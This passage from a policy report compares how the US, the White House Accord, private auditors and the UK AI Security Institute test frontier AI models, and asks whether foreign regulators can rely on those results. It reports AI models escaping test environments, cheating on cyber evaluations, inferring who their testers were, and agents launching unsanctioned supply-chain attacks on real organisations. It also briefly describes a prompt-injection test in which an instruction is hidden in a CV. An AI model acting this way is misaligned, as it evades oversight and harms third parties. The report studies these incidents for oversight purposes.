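Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for separate cyber tests. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They had to consult NIST's director, among others. The order does not mention NIST's safety institute.

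A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the director of CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

Suppose Tarnhill has a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. It wants to give the model to a bank and an electricity company on 1 March, and to everyone else in April. Tarnhill can first ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides that it is, Tarnhill can give the government access for up to 30 days before the bank and the electricity company get it, so from 30 January at the earliest. Tarnhill and the government can also work together to choose these early users, called trusted partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure fix their weaknesses before attackers can use an equally capable model.

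Tarnhill can decline all of this. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even 90 days would have been short compared with a Common Criteria evaluation.

Outsiders can see very little of the process. The benchmark and threshold are classified, and the order gives no public definition of a covered model, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither provides for nor forbids sharing them with foreign governments.

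The voluntary framework setting out how developers take part is also unpublished. The White House finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details shortly before a planned White House briefing. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that the White House would not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to reconsider.

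### What a foreign regulator could do with the result

If Tarnhill writes in its Model Report for the AI Office that "The US government tested this model and did not designate it as covered," this means only that the model's cyber skills were below a threshold that the reader doesn't know. A hurried reader might wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Designation would not mean that the model had failed, either, because it leads to an invitation to share the model, not to a ban.

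The benchmark also covers less than the AI Office needs to know. It measures what a model can do in cyberspace, but not whether Tarnhill's safeguards stop criminals from using those skills. It leaves out the other risks that signatories of the EU Code must consider: loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with biological weapons.

The AI Office can demand documents from Tarnhill, but Tarnhill may have received only the decision, or may not be free to share the rest. The statement still helps the Office decide what to investigate. If Tarnhill reports that its model was covered, the Office has good reason to test the model's cyber safeguards itself and to ask how Tarnhill protects the weights. A report that the model was not covered is a much weaker reason to reduce scrutiny.

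One country can recognize another's test results even when the details are secret or an intelligence agency is involved. Japan, for example, can accept Common Criteria certificates from a body within Spain's intelligence service without seeing the laboratory's full report, because the criteria are public, each certificate identifies one version of a product, and foreign reviewers have examined the Spanish scheme.

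The US could publish something similar for AI models without revealing any test tasks. A one-page statement could give the model version, the dates of access, the types of attack covered, whether the safeguards were on, and the decision. Allied officials with security clearances could inspect the benchmark, much as Common Criteria members inspect each other's evaluations. The AI Office would then know what the American result meant, but would still need a legal basis for relying on it.

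### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord concerns the signatory companies' own controls. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers broadly to AI.

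The Accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer. The last column shows what Tarnhill, which is not a signatory, might do if it followed the Accord.

| Layer | What the Accord calls for | What Tarnhill might do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Install software that halts a training run if the model contacts an outside server |
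| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems found | Have a separate team simulate such contacts to see whether the software reacts |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire a firm to repeat some of the simulations and read the logs |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Have three outside directors question the managers about the firm's findings |

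The passage on hacking followed the same series of escapes from test environments that preceded the AI Office's requests for information. By the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The Accord creates no new legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

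The Accord's most important gap is in the third layer. It does not establish who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, but the objection is sound. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers very different work. Tarnhill could hire an accounting firm that interviews managers and samples records, or a group of hackers who spend a month trying to get the model out of its test environment. Either would satisfy the Accord, and so, it seems, would a firm that had helped Tarnhill design the controls and then examined only the ones that worked.

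Foreign authorities may not see the results in any case. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a duty to publish the reports or send them to any government. The AI Office could ask Tarnhill for its auditor's report under the AI Act, but it would have to work out for itself how much the auditor had examined.

### The deadlines of December 2026

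A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is following up on the Accord. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

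The Accord itself had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

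This order is slightly odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. If the auditor used that month to comment on the drafts, it would be helping to write standards that it must later apply impartially. The standards are also internal, so each company can choose its own. If OpenAI's auditor and Google's both report that the controls meet the company's standards, a regulator in Seoul can't tell which company has the better controls. Common Criteria had the same weakness when vendors wrote security targets without a shared profile.

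### AIUC-1, SOC 2 and the commercial interest in audits

Private audit schemes could fill part of this gap. Desai's example combines two kinds of check and is offered jointly by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents.

SOC 2 is an examination of a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. An independent accounting firm conducts the examination under rules written by the AICPA. In the more thorough version, the accountants test whether the controls worked over a period of months, not only whether they existed on one day. AIUC-1 certification adds technical tests of the AI agent itself, repeated every quarter.

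Pellam's interview chatbot could go through both. Suppose the chatbot reads CVs, answers applicants' questions and books interviews. For SOC 2, accountants might check whether Pellam promptly removed former employees' access to applicants' data. In the technical tests, a tester might hide an instruction in a CV telling the chatbot to send out other applicants' phone numbers, then check whether it does.

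Quarterly retesting suits a product whose language model changes twice a year. If Tarnhill replaces the model the day after a test, Pellam's customers wait about three months for new results. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor returns only once a year and may never test the new model. A Singaporean employer could ask for the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 results before signing a contract, but neither would give Pellam a presumption of conformity in the EU.

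These schemes fit the Accord less well. AIUC-1 covers finished agents, while the Accord also covers models in training, the stage at which some of the worst incidents began. An auditor of Tarnhill's training runs needs access to unreleased models and people who know how such models escape from test environments. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

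Nearly everyone who promotes private assurance also sells it. Accountants earn fees from SOC 2 examinations, and AIUC earns money when companies want its certificate. Schellman, which has certified Anthropic and AWS under ISO/IEC 42001, stands to gain if the Accord's signatories have to use accredited firms. A strict accreditation rule could also shut out non-profit evaluators such as METR, which may know more about frontier models than any accounting firm. AIUC's insurance business does give it a reason to test strictly, because an insurer that has to pay for damage caused by agents loses money if its tests are lenient.

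Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of their work, and reports that state what the assessor left out. These measures would be worth having whether or not Schellman gained clients from them, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did.

### Self-regulation and proposals for a law

The companies' regular meetings could grow into an industry self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI equivalent could decide what qualifies an auditor, keep a list of approved auditors and assign them to companies at random. It would also help regulators abroad, who could assess one body's rules for auditors instead of six companies'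 contracts.

The Accord is still far from this. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but considers other questions unanswered. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, argues that voluntary rules will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. The stockbroker example supports this view. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, so they cannot resign when it fines them, whereas a signatory of the Accord can stop following it at any time with only some damage to its reputation.

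A federal law does not look close. According to Duball, Trump opposes one, Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that an earlier House task force's proposals were "rendered obsolete" by technological change. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, is dated the same day as the executive order. It has sections on NIST's safety institute, transparency, whistleblower protection, and audits by independent verification organisations, an idea that several states have already taken up. Discussion drafts have no legal force, and many never become bills.

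Microsoft did not sign the Accord, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests and qualified third parties would assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increases. Microsoft also wants countries to align their testing of frontier models. The proposal would burden several of Microsoft's competitors, which is a reason for some caution about its motives, but Microsoft also develops AI models and could face the same tests.

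### The case for voluntary and partly secret checks

The government's main argument is that heavy regulation would slow American companies down. In May, Trump cancelled a planned signing of an earlier version of the executive order because of its wording. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Newsday). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has likewise said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

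Trump has also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can catch people who misuse them. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the Accord, which relies on outside auditors. The second is reasonable for ordinary hackers, whose cases the executive order tells prosecutors to prioritize. But in the incidents that led to the Accord, the models did the hacking during the companies' own tests, so there was no criminal user to arrest.

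The companies present safety as good business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety "is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Opinions differ on how much the Accord achieves. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", the same words Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used.

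Voluntary arrangements have practical advantages. Six competitors agreed on four layers of control while Congress could not agree on a bill, and the EU's standards for high-risk AI are more than a year late. A developer may also be more open with an agency that can't fine it. Tarnhill, for example, might give the NSA a version of its model without safeguards but hesitate to give it to the AI Office, which could use the test results against the company.

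The Accord's weakness appears when safety conflicts with a company's plans. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee is meant to prevent this and might have done so at OpenAI, but the Accord offers no further remedy if the board sides with the executives. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

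Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test tasks, because developers could train their models on published tasks and hostile governments would learn which skills worry the United States most. This reasoning applies much less to the rules for taking part. A small developer that was not invited to the August briefing has to decide whether to volunteer its model without knowing how long the tests take, who will see the results or how to challenge a mistake. The White House could publish this information without helping attackers.

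### A separate assessor for the NSA's benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit research organisation, objects to the NSA's double role. By its reading of the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it. Nobody outside the agency has both the authority and the expertise to catch an error. Authority is a little less concentrated than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark, but the NSA takes part at every stage and makes the final decision.

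Such errors are easy to make, as the faulty test environments in the Network's joint cybersecurity tests showed. If the classified benchmark had a similar fault, a dangerous model could fail the tasks and stay below the threshold, so the government would not ask for access to it.

FAS proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned, and have secure premises and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services.

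FAS acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. That seems right if the centres mainly check the benchmark, which they could do before any model arrives. Checking every result as well would be harder to fit into 30 days.

The proposal addresses auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. It does less about their dependence on the government, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint the centres and already pays for much of their work. A second opinion from Lincoln Laboratory might satisfy an American official, but a French official would see one part of the US defence establishment confirming the work of another, in a report that is probably still classified.

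The other half of the FAS proposal would be more useful abroad. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. There are currently no public criteria, and the order leaves open whether foreign companies can qualify. A Danish electricity company that uses the same control software as an American one has the same reason to want early access, and if the criteria were published, it could at least find out whether to apply.

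## The UK AI Security Institute and proposals for what institutes should verify

The UK's AI Security Institute tests American frontier models before release with the developers' agreement, without a treaty or a classified programme. By August 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy. The arrangement depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as has been clear since September 2026, of the White House.

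### A research body inside the government

The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then persuaded the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release. More recently, the institute has made agreements with those three companies and Microsoft. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so it is not an independent regulator, and it cannot order a company to do anything.

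The UK AI Security Institute began with £100 million to last until 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers on its technical team. It pays less than private companies but has still recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

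In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), explained that the institute focuses on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The institute would therefore not check Pellam's bias test, but it might well want to test the Tarnhill model inside the screener.

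### What the institute tests and who sees the results

If Tarnhill gave the institute its next model a month before release, the testers would measure how well the model hacks, how much it helps with chemical and biological weapons, and what it can do as an agent, judging by the institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. They would also try to get past Tarnhill's safeguards, and might check whether the model would sabotage safety research. In its first year, the institute gave priority to models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The institute argues that state evaluators are especially well placed to judge national security risks because they can use information that private testers don't have.

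Early access is most useful when the developer can still change the model before the public uses it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, OpenAI fixed all of them before the release.

The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, but the public sees less of them. When the institute described its early work in February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute would not publish detailed results or methods, because developers or others could use them to manipulate the tests. The institute has since published many of its methods, along with Inspect, the free software it uses to run evaluations. A regulator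 in Singapore can therefore use the same software without seeing everything the institute found.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week.

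The institute used two kinds of cybersecurity test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. In a multi-step simulation, it has to carry out a longer attack in which each step depends on the ones before. The institute had already tested seven other models on two simulated networks it had built for this purpose.

Mythos Preview continued the earlier trend on the capture-the-flag challenges and improved significantly in the simulations. The simulation result matters more to a bank or a hospital, since real attackers usually have to combine several weaknesses. Some weeks later, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that it was the second model to complete one of the simulations.

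A CEPA article describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute's summary refers only to challenges and simulations. An official abroad who relied on the article could easily attribute a stronger claim to the institute than its summary supports.

A score means little unless the official also knows how much text the model was allowed to process during the test. The institute and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models show their full hacking skills only when testers let them process a lot of text. In the Network's earlier joint exercise, doubling the limit on text made almost no difference, but that exercise tested two open models from 2025. The right limit seems to depend on the model.

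Cheating can distort scores as well. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that gets the answer by a forbidden shortcut may look better at hacking than it is. Models can also learn about their testers. When the institute put the open-source agent OpenClaw into an isolated test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the team's research history, despite measures to prevent this. A model that knows who is testing it might behave differently.

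### When the institute's own test went wrong

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it to act outside their task. A later analysis examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on.

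The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, though some security improvements were still to be completed.

The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident publicly. A developer that lends it a dangerous model, or a foreign government that relies on its results, will still want someone else to inspect these controls. The national cybersecurity centre helped with the repairs, but it is part of the same government. A visit by foreign experts, like those under the Common Criteria, would suit a safety institute.

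### The White House asks developers to wait

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

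By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

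Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the institute may have lacked early access to some models for longer. It continued some work on American models, and on 28 September it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

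The institute had never had complete access to developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found it had been unable to test some models before release, despite promises made the previous year. The government was later drafting a bill on AI. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the bill would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and moved the institute out of its government department.

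No such law exists yet. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI safety. They include the lack of a legal power to obtain models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, or action when the institute and a company disagree.

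A legal power would probably help less than its supporters hope. Suppose Parliament required Tarnhill to submit each model before selling it in the UK, and the White House asked Tarnhill to wait. Tarnhill could obey both by delaying the British launch. The institute might then get the model only after American customers had been using it for weeks. The committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers the institute lacks, but it would face the same difficulty with a model not yet on the European market.

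### Best practice first, formal standards later

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan for developing best practice with AI companies. The plan explains that several existing methods of managing risk have fallen behind the technology, and that some dangers now appear while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to identify the controls that developers need most urgently and help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

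The plan adds no legal duties, and the institute states that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. If Tarnhill and its competitors try out a method for stopping a training run when a model contacts an outside server, they may find its faults before a standards committee settles the wording. But companies that help choose the practices can leave out those that would cost them most. The institute would do well to publish which proposals the companies rejected, and why.

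A day later the UK and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" and wide use of appropriate security practices, and look for where common international standards are needed. They will also exchange information on model capabilities, risks and test methods, using the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports. The two governments have promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

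The word "recognition" makes this one of the closest approaches so far to the portability that developers want, but it refers to security practices, and neither government has promised to accept the other's test results. If the UK institute tests Tarnhill's model, the Canadian institute can still repeat the test after receiving the report. It may choose not to if it has seen the logs and had a staff member in London during the evaluation.

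The UK has several other partnerships of this kind.

| Partner | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| France (the research institute Inria) | February 2024 | Cooperation on AI safety research |
| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research and model access, staff transfers |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Standards, information sharing, technical cooperation |
| Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation, shared research findings |
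| Germany | June 2026 | Joint statement on safe development and managing risks |

The American partnership has produced the most practical cooperation. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The 2024 agreement also covered sharing access to models, but it did not prevent the White House's request two years later.

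### Six jobs for institutes

Researchers began proposing wider roles for safety institutes soon after the first ones opened. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a workshop that year where experts suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and act as coordinators. Supporters have since proposed several more specific jobs. Each would give an institute a different relationship with developers, and some would be hard to combine.

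The UK institute mostly tests models, and even some developers want it to continue. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". An institute needs access to models, specialists in each danger and a very secure place to run the tests. It may not need to cover every danger itself, since METR knows more about models that copy themselves and the London company Apollo Research specialises in deceptive ones. Voluntary access creates a conflict of interest, because if the institute publishes a damaging result about Tarnhill's present model, Tarnhill may not give it access to the next one.

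OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, though OpenAI also wants the United States to lead. The UK AI Security Institute already does much of this work. It has published a playbook to help individual researchers and organisations build an evaluation system, and a template that developers can use when they evaluate their safeguards.

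This requires no legal powers, only engineers to maintain the software. But an institute has an interest in defending its own method, especially if it has already published results that depend on it. Shared software can also hide mistakes, and several national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect. If all three teams in the Network's first pilot had used Singapore's faulty scoring code, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look for an error.

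IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* found that institutes' contributions to formal standards vary widely, from light procedures in Japan and the US to standards in the EU that feed directly into regulation. To do this work, institutes would need staff with experience of both AI and standards committees, and with time for projects that can last three years. Experts in an ISO working group are supposed to set national interests aside, which is hard to expect of an institute whose government has told it to promote the country's industry.

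**Accrediting or supervising private assessors.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help set requirements for companies that assess AI in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body, UKAS, would then approve the companies that met them. This division of labour is sensible because UKAS knows how to examine assessors and the institute knows what a competent test of a frontier model looks like. The proposal would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

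The approval might also be useful abroad, since Singapore's accreditation body could recognise it if the worldwide accreditation arrangement covered approvals of this kind. But the proposal also has a commercial purpose. The British government has estimated that the domestic assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope the institute's work will give British companies an advantage. A government that wants this industry to grow has a reason to keep the requirements easy to meet. A second conflict of interest would arise if the institute kept testing models itself, because it would be setting rules for its competitors. A FINRA-style regulator, the subject of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would remove the institute from that position but bring the industry closer to supervising itself.

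**Checking developers' evidence.** The MPs' report treats the lack of independent verification and the lack of access as separate gaps. Tarnhill could give the institute the prompts, logs and scoring rule behind its claim that the model refused 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. The institute would look for missing categories of request, regrade some answers and rerun a small sample. This takes less computing power than a full evaluation, but the institute would need experienced staff who can judge an argument, and a right to see documents that a company would prefer to keep private. The institute has prepared for such work by publishing templates for parts of a safety case.

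However, if the institute tells Tarnhill how to repair a safeguard and later judges whether the safeguard is good enough, it is partly assessing its own advice and has a stake in the result. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can avoid this conflict by not giving advice, but an institute could hardly do the same, because it has to tell developers about dangerous flaws. It could instead have one team find the flaws and another assess the final evidence.

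**Passing results to foreign counterparts.** IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes that members agree which kinds of information to exchange and how to exchange them. It also suggests several levels of membership, with full decision-making powers only for countries that have established institutes. Sharing requires secure channels, staff with the right clearances and usually the developer's permission. If the UK institute found that Tarnhill's model could help a novice make a nerve agent, its duty to keep Tarnhill's information confidential would conflict with its duty to warn allies. Agreements with developers should settle beforehand which duty comes first. They should also cover requests like the White House's, because other governments may share less with an institute that passes everything on.

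An institute could reasonably both run tests and write the test methods, provided outsiders can inspect the methods. Supervising private assessors would be better done by a separate body such as UKAS, for the same reason given in the American debate for splitting the NSA's double role.

### Three routes to international standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. Fort judges each group by its responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interested groups take part and accept the result) and technical expertise. The groups could work in parallel, with AI safety institutes keeping their results consistent.

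| Route | Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | The ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration in Seoul in May 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US–China track | The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
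| Wider formal route | National standards bodies in SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

The scores are Fort's judgements, not measurements. Under the first route, institutes in like-minded countries would write the standards themselves and could later submit them to ISO and IEC, though most would need a wider mandate and more staff. Under the second route, American and Chinese institutions would negotiate a basic level of safety. This would need strong political support and would have to overcome American suspicion of China's conduct in standards bodies. The third route is the easiest to start because the committee already exists, but an institute could only advise its country's national body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group.

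The Network opened in November 2024, two months after Fort wrote, and resembles the first route, although it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy as separate members. It took 20 months to publish its first guidance document, almost as long as the two years that ISO's accelerated schedule allows for a full standard, so the "high" score for responsiveness now looks generous. The countries are also less like-minded than they were, and the US institute might now resist a shared safety threshold. However, the UK institute's October plan moves partway towards the wider mandate that Fort thought it needed.

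China had no formal safety institute in 2024, but CEPA now lists it among the countries that have set one up, which removes one practical obstacle to the US–China track. The political obstacle remains, since the US institute's work includes looking for backdoors in AI from "adversary" countries. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, can imagine governments sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Sharing such warnings requires much less trust than agreeing on a common standard, and could be a realistic first step towards the incident plans that Fort suggests.

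SC 42 has grown from 39 voting members to 49, which strengthens its legitimacy but probably won't make it faster. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on interviews, recommends that traditional standards bodies deal with well-established "trailing-edge" issues and leave the newest technical questions to specialised regulatory intermediaries. An institute could be one of these intermediaries. Under this division, interpretability, Fort's example for the formal route, is a poor fit, because Fort's paper reports NIST's view that it needs more basic research before anyone can standardise it. Formats for logs or model documentation seem better candidates for that route.

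### Objections and the institutes' replies

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to important models, a month after CEPA had praised its strong relationship with Washington. Critics can cite this loss as an argument against the voluntary system. The institute has responded by seeking closer cooperation with developers rather than powers over them. It can still test open models without permission once developers publish the weights, and it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Such tests show the government what attackers can freely use, but they come too late for weaknesses to be fixed before release, as one was in GPT-5.

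Staffing is a harder problem. Thirty models in less than three years is roughly one a month, and each new version may need another test. After the August incident, several of the institute's teams had to work on security before the riskiest evaluations could resume. The institute has tried to save effort with software, including a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. It has also published its playbook, which lets other organisations do some of the work. But it still needs specialists in biology and cybersecurity, whom private companies can pay more. The MPs want the government to retain these specialists, fund them properly and keep their skills up to date.

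The institute argues that publishing test details would help people manipulate the tests. That is a convincing reason to withhold exact prompts and instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't justify leaving a foreign authority to guess the model version, the dates of access, the limit on an agent's text or the number of attempts. The institute could publish these for every evaluation without making later tests easier to manipulate. It could share more detailed results with selected counterparts through the secure channels in the Canadian agreement, although a country outside Five Eyes, such as Singapore or Kenya, would have to rely on the public version.

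People might still read a test as approval even if the institute published everything. The first gap the MPs identified is that the UK has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so the institute has no official pass mark. It can report that Tarnhill's model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but no British law sets how many would be too many.

Tarnhill could still truthfully tell customers that "the UK AI Security Institute tested this model before release", even if the institute had found serious weaknesses that Tarnhill did not fix before launch. Access agreements should therefore require any company that mentions a test to state the model version, what the institute examined and which problems were unfixed at release.

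## Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer and a foreign tester can each have secrets to protect. Tarnhill does not want its weights to leave San Francisco. The AI Office does not want Tarnhill to see its test prompts about nerve agents, because the company could train its next model on them. Normally one side has to reveal its secret, but two techniques can avoid this. In hardware attestation, a protected part of a computer runs the test and signs the result, and the tester has to trust the company that made the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer gives the tester a mathematical proof of the result, which the tester can check without trusting anyone's chip.

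Singapore's safety institute used hardware attestation on a Google model in 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs now work for a model with 400 billion parameters, though slowly. No AI law or standard appears to give either kind of evidence a special legal status.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

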